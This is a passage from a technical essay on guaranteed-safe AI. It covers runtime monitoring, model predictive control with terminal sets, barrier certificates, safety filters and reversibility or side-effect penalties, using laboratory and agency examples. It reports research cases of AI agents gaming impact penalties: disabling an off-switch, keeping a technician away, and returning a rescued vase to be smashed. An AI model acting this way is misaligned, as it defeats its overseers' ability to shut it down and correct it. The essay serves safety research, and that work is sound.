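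A monitor can also report without intervening. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give such monitors three possible verdicts. The verdict is *violated* if no continuation of the record satisfies the specification, *satisfied* if every continuation does, and *undecided* otherwise. Their monitors reach a definite verdict as early as the record allows. For the missing sample, the verdicts at the end of each day would be:

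| Specification | Day 7 | Day 32 | Day 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outbreak ever occurs | Undecided | Undecided | Violated |
| The laboratory eventually contains every release | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The laboratory contains every release within 30 days | Undecided | Violated | Violated |

The monitor never returns "satisfied", even for a well-run laboratory, because an outbreak or a new release could always happen tomorrow. An end date would change this, since "no outbreak within three years" is satisfied on the last day if none has occurred. But for the first 239 days, a monitor checking that specification returns the same verdict for a safe laboratory as for one that released something dangerous on day 2.

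The middle row is more serious. Bauer and colleagues call a record *ugly* if no further observation can ever lead to a definite verdict, and they call a specification *monitorable* if it has no ugly records. For "The laboratory eventually contains every release", the record is ugly from day 0. Specifications that are not monitorable are common in practice. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a widely used collection of software specification patterns, 44 were not monitorable.

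A finite record can still confirm some liveness properties. "Someone eventually destroys this sample" is satisfied on the day it happens, although no finite record can violate it. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, splits the undecided verdict into possible future violation and possible future conformity. A monitor of this kind could flag that a release is still outstanding, which is useful to whoever has to find it, but it could not establish that nobody will ever find it.

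### Recognising a doomed behaviour early

The three verdicts depend on which continuations the monitor considers. An ordinary monitor considers every sequence of states, including physically impossible ones. A *predictive monitor* uses a world model to exclude the impossible ones. It reports a violation as soon as every continuation the model allows breaks the specification, even if the harm has not happened yet.

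For example, the tank's faulty seal fails 300 hours after the temperature passes 45 degrees, whatever anyone does. If the specification is "the seal never fails", an ordinary monitor reports a violation when the seal fails. A predictive monitor that models how the seal fails reports the violation 300 hours earlier, when the temperature passes 45 degrees.

Now suppose the engineers are less sure, and their model allows the seal either to fail after 300 hours or to survive indefinitely. This model is still sound, because it includes what really happens. But it always allows some continuation in which the seal holds, so the predictive monitor gives no warning. A loose model, which makes a verifier so cautious that it refuses safe actions, makes this kind of monitor too slow. This is a problem for guaranteed-safe AI, which relies on loose models where the world is hard to predict.

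A tight model would not fully solve the problem, because the monitor reports a violation only when *no* continuation avoids the harm, and by then it is too late to prevent it. For the laboratory, that report would come on day 10 at the earliest. This is better than day 240, since hospitals could prepare, but the operators would much prefer a warning on day 3, when the harm could still be avoided.

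To warn them in time, the monitor would have to check whether any available policy can still prevent the outbreak, and raise the alarm shortly before none can. Ammann's defence of short windows depends on this same test for a recoverable state, but the test requires the eight-month prediction that short windows were meant to avoid.

Engineers can sometimes make the long-term prediction once, in advance, and turn it into a simple rule such as "never pass 45 degrees", which a monitor can enforce by reading a thermometer. If the prediction is wrong, the limit will be wrong too, and the monitor will still enforce it.

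Predictive monitoring also requires a model of the system, so it lacks one advantage of ordinary monitoring. Bauer and colleagues point out that runtime verification works on black-box systems for which nobody has a model.

### Probabilities and counterfactuals

All of these conclusions apply to requirements that a single complete behaviour either meets or breaks. Dalrymple's example specification instead limits a probability and compares what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. One observed history is not enough to determine either the probability or the result of the comparison.

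Suppose the laboratory has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an outbreak, a hundred times a limit of one in ten thousand. It would still have a 99% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 99.99% for a laboratory exactly at the limit, so a year without an outbreak hardly helps to tell them apart. Showing from records alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below the limit would take about 30,000 outbreak-free laboratory-years, all independent and with similar risks, plus enough follow-up for any delayed outbreaks to appear. An outbreak would be strong evidence against the claimed limit but would not strictly refute it, because a laboratory within the limit could still contribute to one.

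A monitor could instead track the world model's estimate of the probability of an outbreak, given the record so far. "This probability never exceeds one in ten thousand" is a safety property, and the first day above the limit completes a bad prefix. This might be quite valuable, because a suspicious order on day 2 could raise the probability months before anyone is ill. But the probability is still a forecast, and the monitor only updates the forecast's starting point.

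The counterfactual is harder to observe. Imagine two worlds with identical records up to and including the outbreak. In one, a second laboratory would have released the same organism if the first had not. Under Dalrymple's specification, the harm may count against the AI only in the other world, where nobody else would have released it, yet a monitor that reads the record must give the same verdict in both. Comparing many laboratories with and without the AI system might show an average difference, but would not establish what caused this outbreak.

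Schneider describes a similar difficulty in computer security. Whether a program leaks information about a secret depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different, so a rule against leaks is a condition on the whole set of possible runs. Such a rule is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so their theorem about splitting properties does not apply to it, and no monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce it exactly.

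A verifier does not have this limitation, because it can analyse many possible runs inside the world model, including those in which the AI does nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. Even with a perfect formalisation, monitoring would be a weaker check on predictions about harm than on predictions about temperatures or stock levels. Operators can compare a predicted temperature with the actual temperature next week, but they cannot observe what would have happened that week without the AI.

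## Ending each window in a state that can be kept safe

Weekly renewal relies on safe mode, which may come too late to stop something the AI system has already started. Control engineers face a milder version of this problem when a machine can plan only seconds ahead but must run for years. They keep the short plan and add a condition on the state it ends in.

### How a finite plan becomes an unlimited guarantee

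The method is *model predictive control*. The controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. Chemical plants began using it successfully in the 1970s. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, sets out the problem that the controller solves each time. Write x(j) for the state after j steps, u(j) for the action at that step and f for the model, so that x(j+1) = f(x(j), u(j)). Starting from the measured state x(0), the controller looks for N actions that keep some cost low, such as fuel, and that meet three constraints:

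- every action u(j) is one that the equipment can perform
- every state from x(0) to x(N−1) is acceptable
- the last state, x(N), lies in a set T.

T is a *terminal invariant set*. It contains only acceptable states, and a known policy κ keeps the system inside it. In symbols, if x is in T, then κ(x) is a permitted action and f(x, κ(x)) is also in T. The simplest example is a single state in which the system can rest, such as a car being parked.

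With this condition, one valid plan at the start is enough to ensure that there will always be another. Engineers call this *recursive feasibility*, and the proof is short:

1. The current plan is u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1). It passes through acceptable states and ends at x(N), inside T.
2. The controller carries out u(0). If the model is right, the system is now at x(1), as the plan predicted.
3. Drop the first action from the plan and append the safe policy's action at the end. The new plan is u(1), …, u(N−1), κ(x(N)).
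4. The new plan passes through x(1), …, x(N−1), which the old plan had already checked, and then x(N), which is acceptable because everything in T is. Its last action keeps the system in T.
5. So a valid plan exists at the next step, and the same argument applies there, and at every step after that.

The controller will usually find a better plan than this leftover one, but it always has a plan to fall back on. Grüne credits the now-standard framework to a 2000 survey by Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert.

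In the renewal cycle, κ is safe mode. A certificate with a terminal condition covers the coming week and also establishes that safe mode will work indefinitely from whatever state the week ends in. The first premise of the delayed-harm objection then fails, because an action that starts an unstoppable process towards harm cannot leave the system in T. Ammann's backup controller can also use the terminal condition to test whether a state is recoverable, since any state from which a valid plan reaches T is recoverable.

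But the state has to include whatever the harm depends on. For the tank with the faulty seal, switching off the heater keeps the temperature below 60 degrees, but "below 60 degrees" can serve as a terminal invariant set only if the state also records whether the tank has ever passed 45 degrees.

### A car and a wall

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m away. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s each second. A controller checks the specification "do not hit the wall" only one second ahead, so it lets the car continue. After that second the car is 10 m from the wall and has hit nothing. But stopping from 20 m/s takes v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m, so the crash was already unavoidable when the check passed.

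A terminal condition would require each window to end in T, the set of states in which the stopping distance is no greater than the distance to the wall, v²/10 ≤ d. Full braking keeps the car in T because each metre travelled reduces both distances by one metre. At 30 m, the best available plan is to brake at once. A second later the car is 12.5 m from the wall, doing 15 m/s, and needs 22.5 m to stop. It is still 10 m short, so no plan passes the check.

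This car will hit the wall at 10 m/s even if the controller refuses to continue at 20 m/s and brakes immediately. The proof of recursive feasibility assumes a valid plan at the start, and this car never had one. If the controller had applied the condition when the car was farther away, it would have allowed another second at 20 m/s only from at least 60 m, leaving the 40 m needed to stop. The car would then never have reached 30 m at that speed. Likewise, operators who add a terminal condition to an AI system that has run for a year first have to show that its past actions have not already put it in an unrecoverable state.

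The window can be as short as one second because someone worked out the formula v²/10 beforehand. If the engineers knew only that a stationary car is safe, T would contain only stationary cars, and a plan starting at 20 m/s would need four seconds to reach it. A larger terminal set allows a shorter window, but someone has to do the long-range reasoning once beforehand to find out what belongs in it.

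Engineers can sometimes drop the terminal condition and plan further ahead instead. Grüne describes such a result for controllers that steer towards a resting state. A safe neighbourhood of that state has to exist, but engineers don't need to know its extent. The result is useful for industrial control but not for guaranteed-safe AI with one-week windows, because it needs a longer look-ahead to replace the terminal set.

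### Containing an epidemic

Suppose an organism has escaped from the laboratory and each case infects three others. Public health measures can cut transmission by 60%, so each case infects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 others. Ten cases lead to twelve, and after thirteen rounds there are about 107. If the specification limits current cases to K, K cases still lead to 1.2K in the next round, so the set "at most K cases" is invariant only when K is zero.

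If the measures cut transmission by 70%, each case infects 0.9 others. Ten cases lead to nine, and the whole chain comes to about 100 cases, including the first ten. "At most ten current cases, with the measures in force" may then be a terminal invariant set, if the specification can tolerate a hundred illnesses and people keep the measures up. At 0.9, a hundred current cases take 44 rounds of infection to fall below one, which is ten months if a round lasts a week. If people tire and the reduction slips to 65%, each case infects 1.05 others and the epidemic grows again.

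Researchers have worked out such sets for a different specification, a limit on how many people are infected at once. Esterhuizen, Aschenbruck and colleagues (2020), in *Maintaining Hard Infection Caps in Epidemics via the Theory of Barriers*, point out that epidemiologists often design measures to bring infections down to zero eventually, without considering how high they may peak on the way. They classify epidemics from "comfortable" to "desperate" according to the model's parameters. *Optimality of vaccination for an SIR epidemic with an ICU constraint* (2024) distinguishes three sets of starting states:

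- the *viable* set, from which some vaccination policy keeps infections under the limit forever
- the *no-effort* set, from which infections stay under the limit with no vaccination at all
- the *forward invariant* set, from which they stay under it whatever the vaccination policy.

With a limit of this kind, even a reproduction number of 1.2 may be containable, because people become immune as they recover and the epidemic runs short of new hosts. In the standard model with lasting immunity, an epidemic that starts at 1.2 peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once. Hospitals that can cope with 2% would stay within their limit, but about 31% of the population would have been ill by the end. A health ministry might have to accept that outcome, but it would violate a specification meant to prevent outbreaks.

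The viable set also assumes an authority that vaccinates people, which the laboratory's operators cannot do. *Model Predictive Control Tailored to Epidemic Models* (2021) uses a stricter terminal set, which contains only states that remain acceptable under any control. For the laboratory, the equivalent would be to end each week in a state that leads to no outbreak, whatever health authorities do later. In practice, this probably means that nothing dangerous has escaped.

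Delays complicate the sets further. *Viability and control of a delayed SIR epidemic* (2024) treats the state as a stretch of recent history instead of a single day's count, because earlier events still affect what comes next. Similarly, to tell whether it was in such a set, a laboratory would need to know both its current stock and what had left the building in the preceding weeks.

### Could the agency have such a set?

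In the agency case, T would have to be a set of states in which officials can take the permits back and remain able to handle them. Suppose two officials who can work unaided leave each year, and training one successor a year takes the spare time of five such officials. Ten capable officials can train just enough successors to replace the two who leave. Nine can train only 1.8 a year on average, so the shortfall from ten grows by a fifth each year, and no capable officials are left after about thirteen years.

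Under these invented numbers, "at least ten capable officials" is a terminal invariant set, and the policy for staying in it is to keep training as many successors as possible. The operators would renew the AI system's certificate only if the week was sure to end with ten or more capable officials. This improves on the specification that allowed a 1% loss every week, because the verifier would block renewal while the agency could still recover.

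But the operators do not control whether the policy is carried out. A legislature might see that permits are being issued quickly and cut the budget for training officials. If the world model allows for the possibility that people will end the training, no number of officials is enough forever. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as sensors.

A three-year claim is more realistic. If at most two capable officials leave each year, an agency with sixteen of them will still have at least ten after three years, even if training stops. Making this claim requires testing officials' unaided work and knowing the retirement rate, but it doesn't require predicting what the legislature will do about training. The claim still depends on no more than two officials leaving each year, and a better-paying employer could hire away more than that in a month.

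### When the model is slightly wrong

The word *nominal* in Grüne's title means that the proof assumes the model matches the real system. If it doesn't, the second step of the proof fails, because the system may not be at x(1) after the first action.

One solution is a *robust invariant set*, a set of states that the policy can keep the system within under every outcome the model allows. If the car's brakes could decelerate it at anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the terminal condition becomes v²/8 ≤ d, and the car needs 50 m rather than 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. Allowing for ice, with braking of only 2 m/s², would raise this to 100 m. If the model allowed for total brake failure, the set would contain only states in which the car is already stationary. A sound but very loose model can therefore leave a terminal set so small that the AI system can do almost nothing useful.

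The epidemic has less room for error. If biologists know only that each case would infect between 2.5 and 3.5 others, a 70% reduction might still leave each case infecting as many as 1.05. A containing set exists for the whole range only if the measures cut transmission by more than 71.4%.

### Small chances of leaving the set

Some disturbances have no limit. If random shocks can be arbitrarily large, however rarely, no bounded set is robust against all of them. Suppose that wherever the system is in the set, it has at least a probability p of leaving during the next week. The chance that it is still inside after n weeks is then at most

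(1 − p)ⁿ

which tends to zero. The similar formula for model error gave a floor on the probability of safety, but this one gives a ceiling, so the system is certain to leave eventually.

The system may take a long time to leave, though. If p is one in 10,000 per week, the system has a 98.5% chance of staying inside for three years and about a 59% chance of staying inside for a century. To keep the chance of leaving within three years below the target of one in 10,000, p would have to be below about one in 1.6 million per week. This is demanding, but it does not require a guarantee for all time.

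A *barrier certificate* is a way to prove such a bound without following every possible path. It is a function B that gives each state a score of zero or more, with a score of at most γ in the starting states and at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose that from any state the score rises by at most c per step on average. Then, as Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, show,

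P(the system reaches an unsafe state within n steps) ≤ γ + cn

Intuitively, a score that starts low and drifts up slowly cannot reach 1 in many runs, because those runs would pull the average up too far. According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most existing work on verifying the safety of random systems uses this approach.

If c is zero, so that the score never rises on average, B is a *supermartingale* and the bound stays at γ forever. But Jagtap and colleagues note that this assumes the system settles into a resting state where its randomness vanishes. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) repeats the warning. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) calls the supermartingale condition overly restrictive and instead derives bounds for finite periods that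 are often tighter than γ + cn, especially when noise is high.

The contained epidemic illustrates the condition. Each case infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak starts with one case, and the unsafe states are those with 100 or more current cases. Let B be the number of current cases divided by 100. B starts at 0.01 and falls on average, so the chance of ever reaching 100 cases is at most 1%. The randomness vanishes when B is zero, because no one has the infection to spread.

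Now suppose one new case arrives from outside every ten weeks on average. Zero is no longer a resting state, and B can rise by up to 0.001 a week on average. If a round of infection takes a week, the bounds are as follows.

| Period | No cases from outside | One case from outside every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 6.2% |
| Three years | 1% | 16.6% |
| Ten years | 1% | 53% |
| Twenty years | 1% | No information (the bound exceeds 100%) |

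The true risk in the right-hand column is probably much lower, but it still grows because each arrival could start a large chain. A laboratory that keeps handling dangerous samples is more like this column than the left-hand one, because each week's work could cause a release.

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) cites necessary and sufficient conditions for infinite-time bounds. Continued improvements in the theory can tighten loose bounds, but they cannot eliminate a recurring risk.

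### Predictive safety filters

Engineers have built this machinery around untrusted AI controllers. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a *predictive safety filter*, which sits between a learning algorithm and the equipment. When the algorithm proposes an action, the filter searches for a plan that starts with that action, or with one as close to it as possible, and ends in a terminal safe set. If it cannot find such a plan, it follows the rest of the last plan it found. At the end of that plan, the system is in the terminal safe set and the safe policy takes over.

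The filter requires no information about how the algorithm works or what its objective is, and it could equally sit between a human driver and a car. It tolerates some model error by tightening the limits at each successive step of the plan, which leaves room to correct deviations. It also plans only through regions where the model is known to be accurate enough.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum with two state variables, angle and speed. The learning algorithm had to swing the pendulum from hanging down to pointing up, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. The terminal set consisted of slow-moving states within 30 degrees of hanging down, and the safe policy was to apply no force. With the filter, the algorithm succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of experience, and never broke a limit, whereas it did break limits without the filter.

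The filter planned 20 steps ahead. With this experiment's settings, the tightening reduces the limits to about 62% of their original size by step 20, and it would leave no permitted states by step 58. Planning much further ahead would therefore have made the filter useless, but a terminal set let it use a short plan.

The unlimited guarantee still depends on assuming a bound on the model's error. Wabersich and Zeilinger stress that this bound has to hold at every future step, including in the limit. They allow it to fail with a small probability, but this is the total probability over all time. In the pendulum experiment, they chose the amount of tightening by running random simulations, which is sensible engineering but provides weaker evidence than a proof.

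In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second planning problem, which always has a solution, to steer the system back towards states from which the original filter works. This helps if briefly leaving those states is harmless, but not if leaving them means that somebody has been infected.

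More recent work, including *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), applies the filters to neural-network models, which should let the filters protect more kinds of machines.

### Learned certificates

Finding a terminal invariant set or a barrier certificate is often the hardest part. Grüne says that even checking whether a given set of acceptable states has the required property is very difficult in general. Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes having an AI system train a neural network to serve as the certificate. A small, trusted checker would then test whether the network met the conditions. If it failed, the checker's counterexamples would guide the next attempt.

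Ammann lists the *reach-avoid supermartingale* as one type of certificate, which bounds the chance that a system reaches its target while avoiding unsafe states. She suggests that such learned certificates might show that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, where a closed-form proof may be infeasible. The thesis calls the approach promising but gives no figures for how large a system it can handle. A national grid is a much larger system than a two-variable pendulum, so this is a research plan more than evidence that the problem is solved.

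### What has to stay true

A terminal invariant set does not require a forecast of every trajectory. The car's controller depends on the brakes delivering at least 5 m/s² whenever the car is in T, for as long as the car is in use, but not on where the driver will go next year. The laboratory could use the sealed-storage invariant in the same way, with the added condition that nobody has been exposed. Operators could defend it without predicting future experiments if they can show that the storage holds and that they have recognised every dangerous sample. There is still no equivalent for research results, except perhaps a ban on whole subjects.

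Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping a physics model valid by adding to the specification a requirement that the system never leave the domain where the theory is accurate. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter similarly plans only through regions where its model is reliable. This works when a model's accuracy depends on the state of the system. For example, the laws governing a brake disc will be the same in three years, so keeping the disc within its tested temperatures keeps the model valid.

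An agency's model can go out of date while every number in it stays within bounds. New legislation might change what a permit application involves, or applicants might start using AI to write applications that are harder to assess. The agency could still have its ten officials who passed last year's test, even if none of them could now decide a permit unaided.

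## Requiring that actions can be undone

Finding a terminal invariant set requires working out in advance which states lead to harm. A reversibility requirement seems to avoid this work. If the AI system may take only actions that someone can undo, the operators can wait to see how each one turns out and undo it if they don't like the result. They don't have to predict an outbreak in month eight or guess what a legislature will do about training budgets.

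Most attempts to build this requirement into AI systems come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The methods work fairly well for simulated robots, but each needs some knowledge of the future.

### What has to be possible

In temporal logic, the requirement is AG EF *home*. AG means "at every point on every possible path", and EF means "some path from here eventually reaches". So from every state the system could get into, a return to *home* is possible. Suppose the laboratory owns a van, and *home* means that the van is in its garage. Other requirements sound similar:

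- AG AF *home* means that the van always *will* return eventually. If the van could return but nobody ever drives it back, AG EF *home* holds and AG AF *home* does not.
- AG *safe* means that the van never harms anyone. A van that hits a cyclist and drives home was always able to return. A van that breaks down for good in a parking space harms nobody but can't return.
- *Ergodicity* is a condition on a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. The process is ergodic if, from any state, some policy reaches any other state with probability one.

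If *home* is exactly the starting state, AG EF *home* comes close to ergodicity, because the van can get from any place it can reach to any other by way of the garage. EF *home* alone is much weaker, because it requires only that a way back exists now, however unlikely. If the van has a single one-in-a-million chance to return, EF *home* holds until the van misses that chance, but AG EF *home* fails from the start because the van could end up with no way back.

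Requiring that a way back exists creates a problem for guaranteed-safe AI, because a sound over-approximation is no longer conservative. Suppose a tank's drain valve has jammed for good, but the model allows it either to open or to stick each time someone tries it. When the verifier checks that "the tank never exceeds 60 degrees", this extra behaviour could only cause a false alarm. But when it checks that "someone can always empty the tank", it would accept opening the valve as a way back, even though the real valve is jammed. To be safe again, the verifier must look for one return policy that works under *every* behaviour the model allows.

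Watching a single run of the system cannot establish AG EF *home* either, because the formula concerns journeys that the van could have made but didn't.

### Planning a way back

Most learning algorithms assume ergodicity, and most physical systems lack it, since a crashed helicopter cannot fly home. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed limiting the chance of getting stuck instead of assuming it away. They call an outbound policy π_o *δ-safe* if some return policy π_r satisfies

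P(the system gets back to s₀ | it follows π_o until time T, then π_r) ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state and T is the time when the operators recall the system. The probability covers both chance and the planner's uncertainty about which model is right.

The planner needs one return policy that it can commit to without knowing which model is right. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, one of two routes is certain to lead back, but each is equally likely to be the right one and the planner doesn't know which. They count this as unsafe. Similarly, a laboratory that knows some drug would cure an infection, but not which drug, does not yet have a return policy.

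They proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their algorithm instead imposes a stricter condition that it can compute quickly. This condition guarantees that a policy is δ-safe, but it also rules out some δ-safe policies.

The first tests used grids in which each square had a height from 1 to 5. The explorer could drop down any cliff but could climb only one level at a time. On random grids, the safety constraint increased the share of the map that the explorer saw, because unconstrained explorers kept getting stuck. The second test simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it had 15,000 steps.

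| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. The most productive rover was allowed up to a 30% chance of not getting home, which is acceptable for exploring a simulated planet but not for handling pathogens. No rover could meet a requirement to get home with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later offered similar guarantees with less computation.

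In these tests, the harm is that the rover immediately loses the ability to return. A laboratory that releases something dangerous, by contrast, can itself carry on as normal.

### Learning a way back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had a robot learn two policies together, one for doing a task and one for undoing it. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could return the robot to its starting state afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. If the robot still hasn't returned after a set number of attempts, a person performs a "hard" reset.

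In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm pushing a puck needed half as many hard resets as with ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. For a simulated cheetah running on a cliff, hard resets fell about tenfold.

Eysenbach and colleagues admit that the system can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. That is tolerable for a simulated cheetah, but not for a system that could cause an outbreak, because it might have to cause one before learning to avoid it, and no operator could undo the outbreak.

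Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from recorded experience, without labels. They train a neural network to predict which of two events, shown in random order, came first. A glass on a table always comes before the same glass in pieces, so the network can learn to predict the order confidently, which suggests an irreversible change. A bouncing ball goes up and down, so the network can't reliably predict which position came first. The system can then penalise actions that look irreversible or block them.

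*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) reports that blocking irreversible actions let even a controller that chose actions at random balance a pole on a cart for 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. The puzzle game Sokoban is harder because about half the levels require at least one irreversible move, though only about 1% of moves are irreversible. In one example, undoing a single push took 17 actions.

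The network compares events only if they fall within a fixed window of time. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this for forcing short-horizon judgements, and makes the horizon adjustable. But this helps only if someone knows how long the horizon should be. With a window of a week, the network would never compare the laboratory's step on day 2 with the outbreak on day 240.

States that do not change are also a problem. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that an object lying out of reach on the floor looks the same from one moment to the next. The order of two identical states gives no information, so the classifier cannot distinguish an object harmlessly at rest from one the robot has lost for good. The agency's paperwork poses the same problem if it looks the same every week.

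Shaik and Venkataraman tested a range of methods, including *Leave no Trace*, on simulated tasks in which they could adjust how hard it was to recover from a mistake. As recovery became harder, the learning methods without outside resets got trapped more often. These methods never got trapped in matching versions of the tasks, where the obstacles had the same shape but escape was possible.

They also built a shield that predicts when recovery is about to become impossible and takes control. In one task, a robot arm pushes a cube that may slide off a table. At the setting where the cube was most likely to fall, the shield's predictions scored 0.976, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The cube still fell 95% of the time, because the arm could not reach around to stop it. Giving the shield information from the simulator about which states were recoverable did not help.

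Those verdicts come from saving the complete state of the simulated world, trying to return to an earlier state, and then restoring the saved state whether or not the attempt succeeded. This is a very good test of reversibility, but nobody can save and restore the complete state of a real laboratory.

### Penalising lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a ban on irreversible actions would rule out making an omelette. They instead subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the AI breaks eggs for breakfast but walks around a vase. A simple penalty for making the original state unreachable hits its maximum after one broken vase, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to it.

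Their alternative, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of access to all states s:

d = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures how easily the AI can get from x to s, and |S| is the number of states. In a test where a robot had to push a box out of its way, the simple penalty let the robot push the box irreversibly into a corner. Relative reachability made the robot take a longer path that left the box movable.

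Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the AI could earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an AI that disables its off-switch keeps options it would otherwise lose.

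Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random, and five were enough. Breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so protecting a few arbitrary goals tends to protect the one the designers forgot to specify. With a model for looking ahead, the method passed all five of its grid-world tests, while relative reachability failed two and an ordinary learner failed three. These worlds had only a few squares and five possible actions, so the result may not carry over to a laboratory.

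The version without look-ahead failed the off-switch test because its penalty missed most of the delayed effect of disabling the switch. The AI had two steps to disable the switch before being shut down. For a goal that earns one point for every step the AI stays on, with each point worth 0.4% less than the one before, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the AI could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250.

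Turner and colleagues fixed this by comparing what happens nine steps later. Krakovna and colleagues note that a comparison at a single later step misses anything that happens after it, so they add up the differences over all future steps, giving distant ones less weight. Both versions need a model to predict what happens next.

If each step were a day, nine steps from the release on day 2 would reach day 11, just after the point of no return on day 10. The penalty could then reflect the lost ability to recall the organism 229 days before the outbreak. But the auxiliary values would have to reflect that nobody can recall the organism after day 10, and they would have to count its escape as a loss.

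*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting the penalty's weight during operation, with guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This is better than choosing the weight by hand, but the adjustment depends on feedback, which would arrive eight months late for the outbreak. A low average rate of bad outcomes could also still include a pandemic.

### Compared with what?

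Each of these penalties compares the present with a *baseline*, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the AI is penalized. Suppose the laboratory has ten irreplaceable tissue samples in a failing freezer that will ruin them all by Wednesday. On Monday, the AI moves them to a working freezer. On Wednesday, a technician uses up three. On Thursday, the AI uses up four, leaving three.

| Baseline | Samples in the baseline | Verdict after Thursday |
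|---|---|---|
| Starting state (Monday morning) | 10 | Seven lost |
| Inaction (the AI never acted) | 0 | None lost, and three more than expected |
| Stepwise inaction (the AI did nothing on Thursday) | 7 | Four lost |

Under the starting-state baseline, the technician's three samples count against the AI, which gives it a reason to keep the technician away. Krakovna and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the robot took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

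The inaction baseline has a different fault. If the penalty counts only losses, the AI can use up the last three samples without penalty. If it counts any change, the AI can remove the penalty entirely by destroying the samples. In another test, a robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to be smashed, as it would have been without the robot.

The stepwise baseline gives the most sensible answer here, and it avoided both faults in the experiments. But it still depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The AI then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, once the agency's officials can no longer decide permits on their own, doing nothing would leave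 the permits undecided, so almost anything the AI does looks good by comparison.

Dalrymple's example specification has the same problem. Someone has to fix the date from which the AI does nothing and also specify who does the work instead.

### Undo buttons for AI agents

Recent work applies reversibility to language-model agents that use software tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts their actions into four classes:

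- actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file
- actions with an exact inverse
- actions that the agent can compensate for, at a cost
- actions with permanent effects.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) also proposes reversibility classes. According to *Revisable by Design*, improving the model or planner cannot make a past action easier to undo. Developers have to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end. If 95% of a task's actions can be undone without effort or loss, a run of 1,000 actions will include, on average, 50 that cannot.

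*POLAR* (2026) gives each proposed action a graded reversibility score and shows the steps to undo it before anyone approves it. It contrasts this with two earlier systems that borrow from databases. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for an "undo agent" to revert.

This would suit the laboratory's ordering and scheduling software, since most orders can be cancelled and most bookings moved. But an email asking people to ignore an earlier email only compensates for it and doesn't undo it, because they have already read the first one.

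### Where the long horizon comes back

A reversibility requirement does not always avoid long-horizon predictions, because undoing an action is itself a future event. The claim that we could get the sample back is a prediction about couriers, freezers and the recipient's cooperation, and it is a modest one if the recall takes a few days. The claim that the officials could take the permits back is harder to maintain for three years, because it depends on who leaves and who trains their successors.

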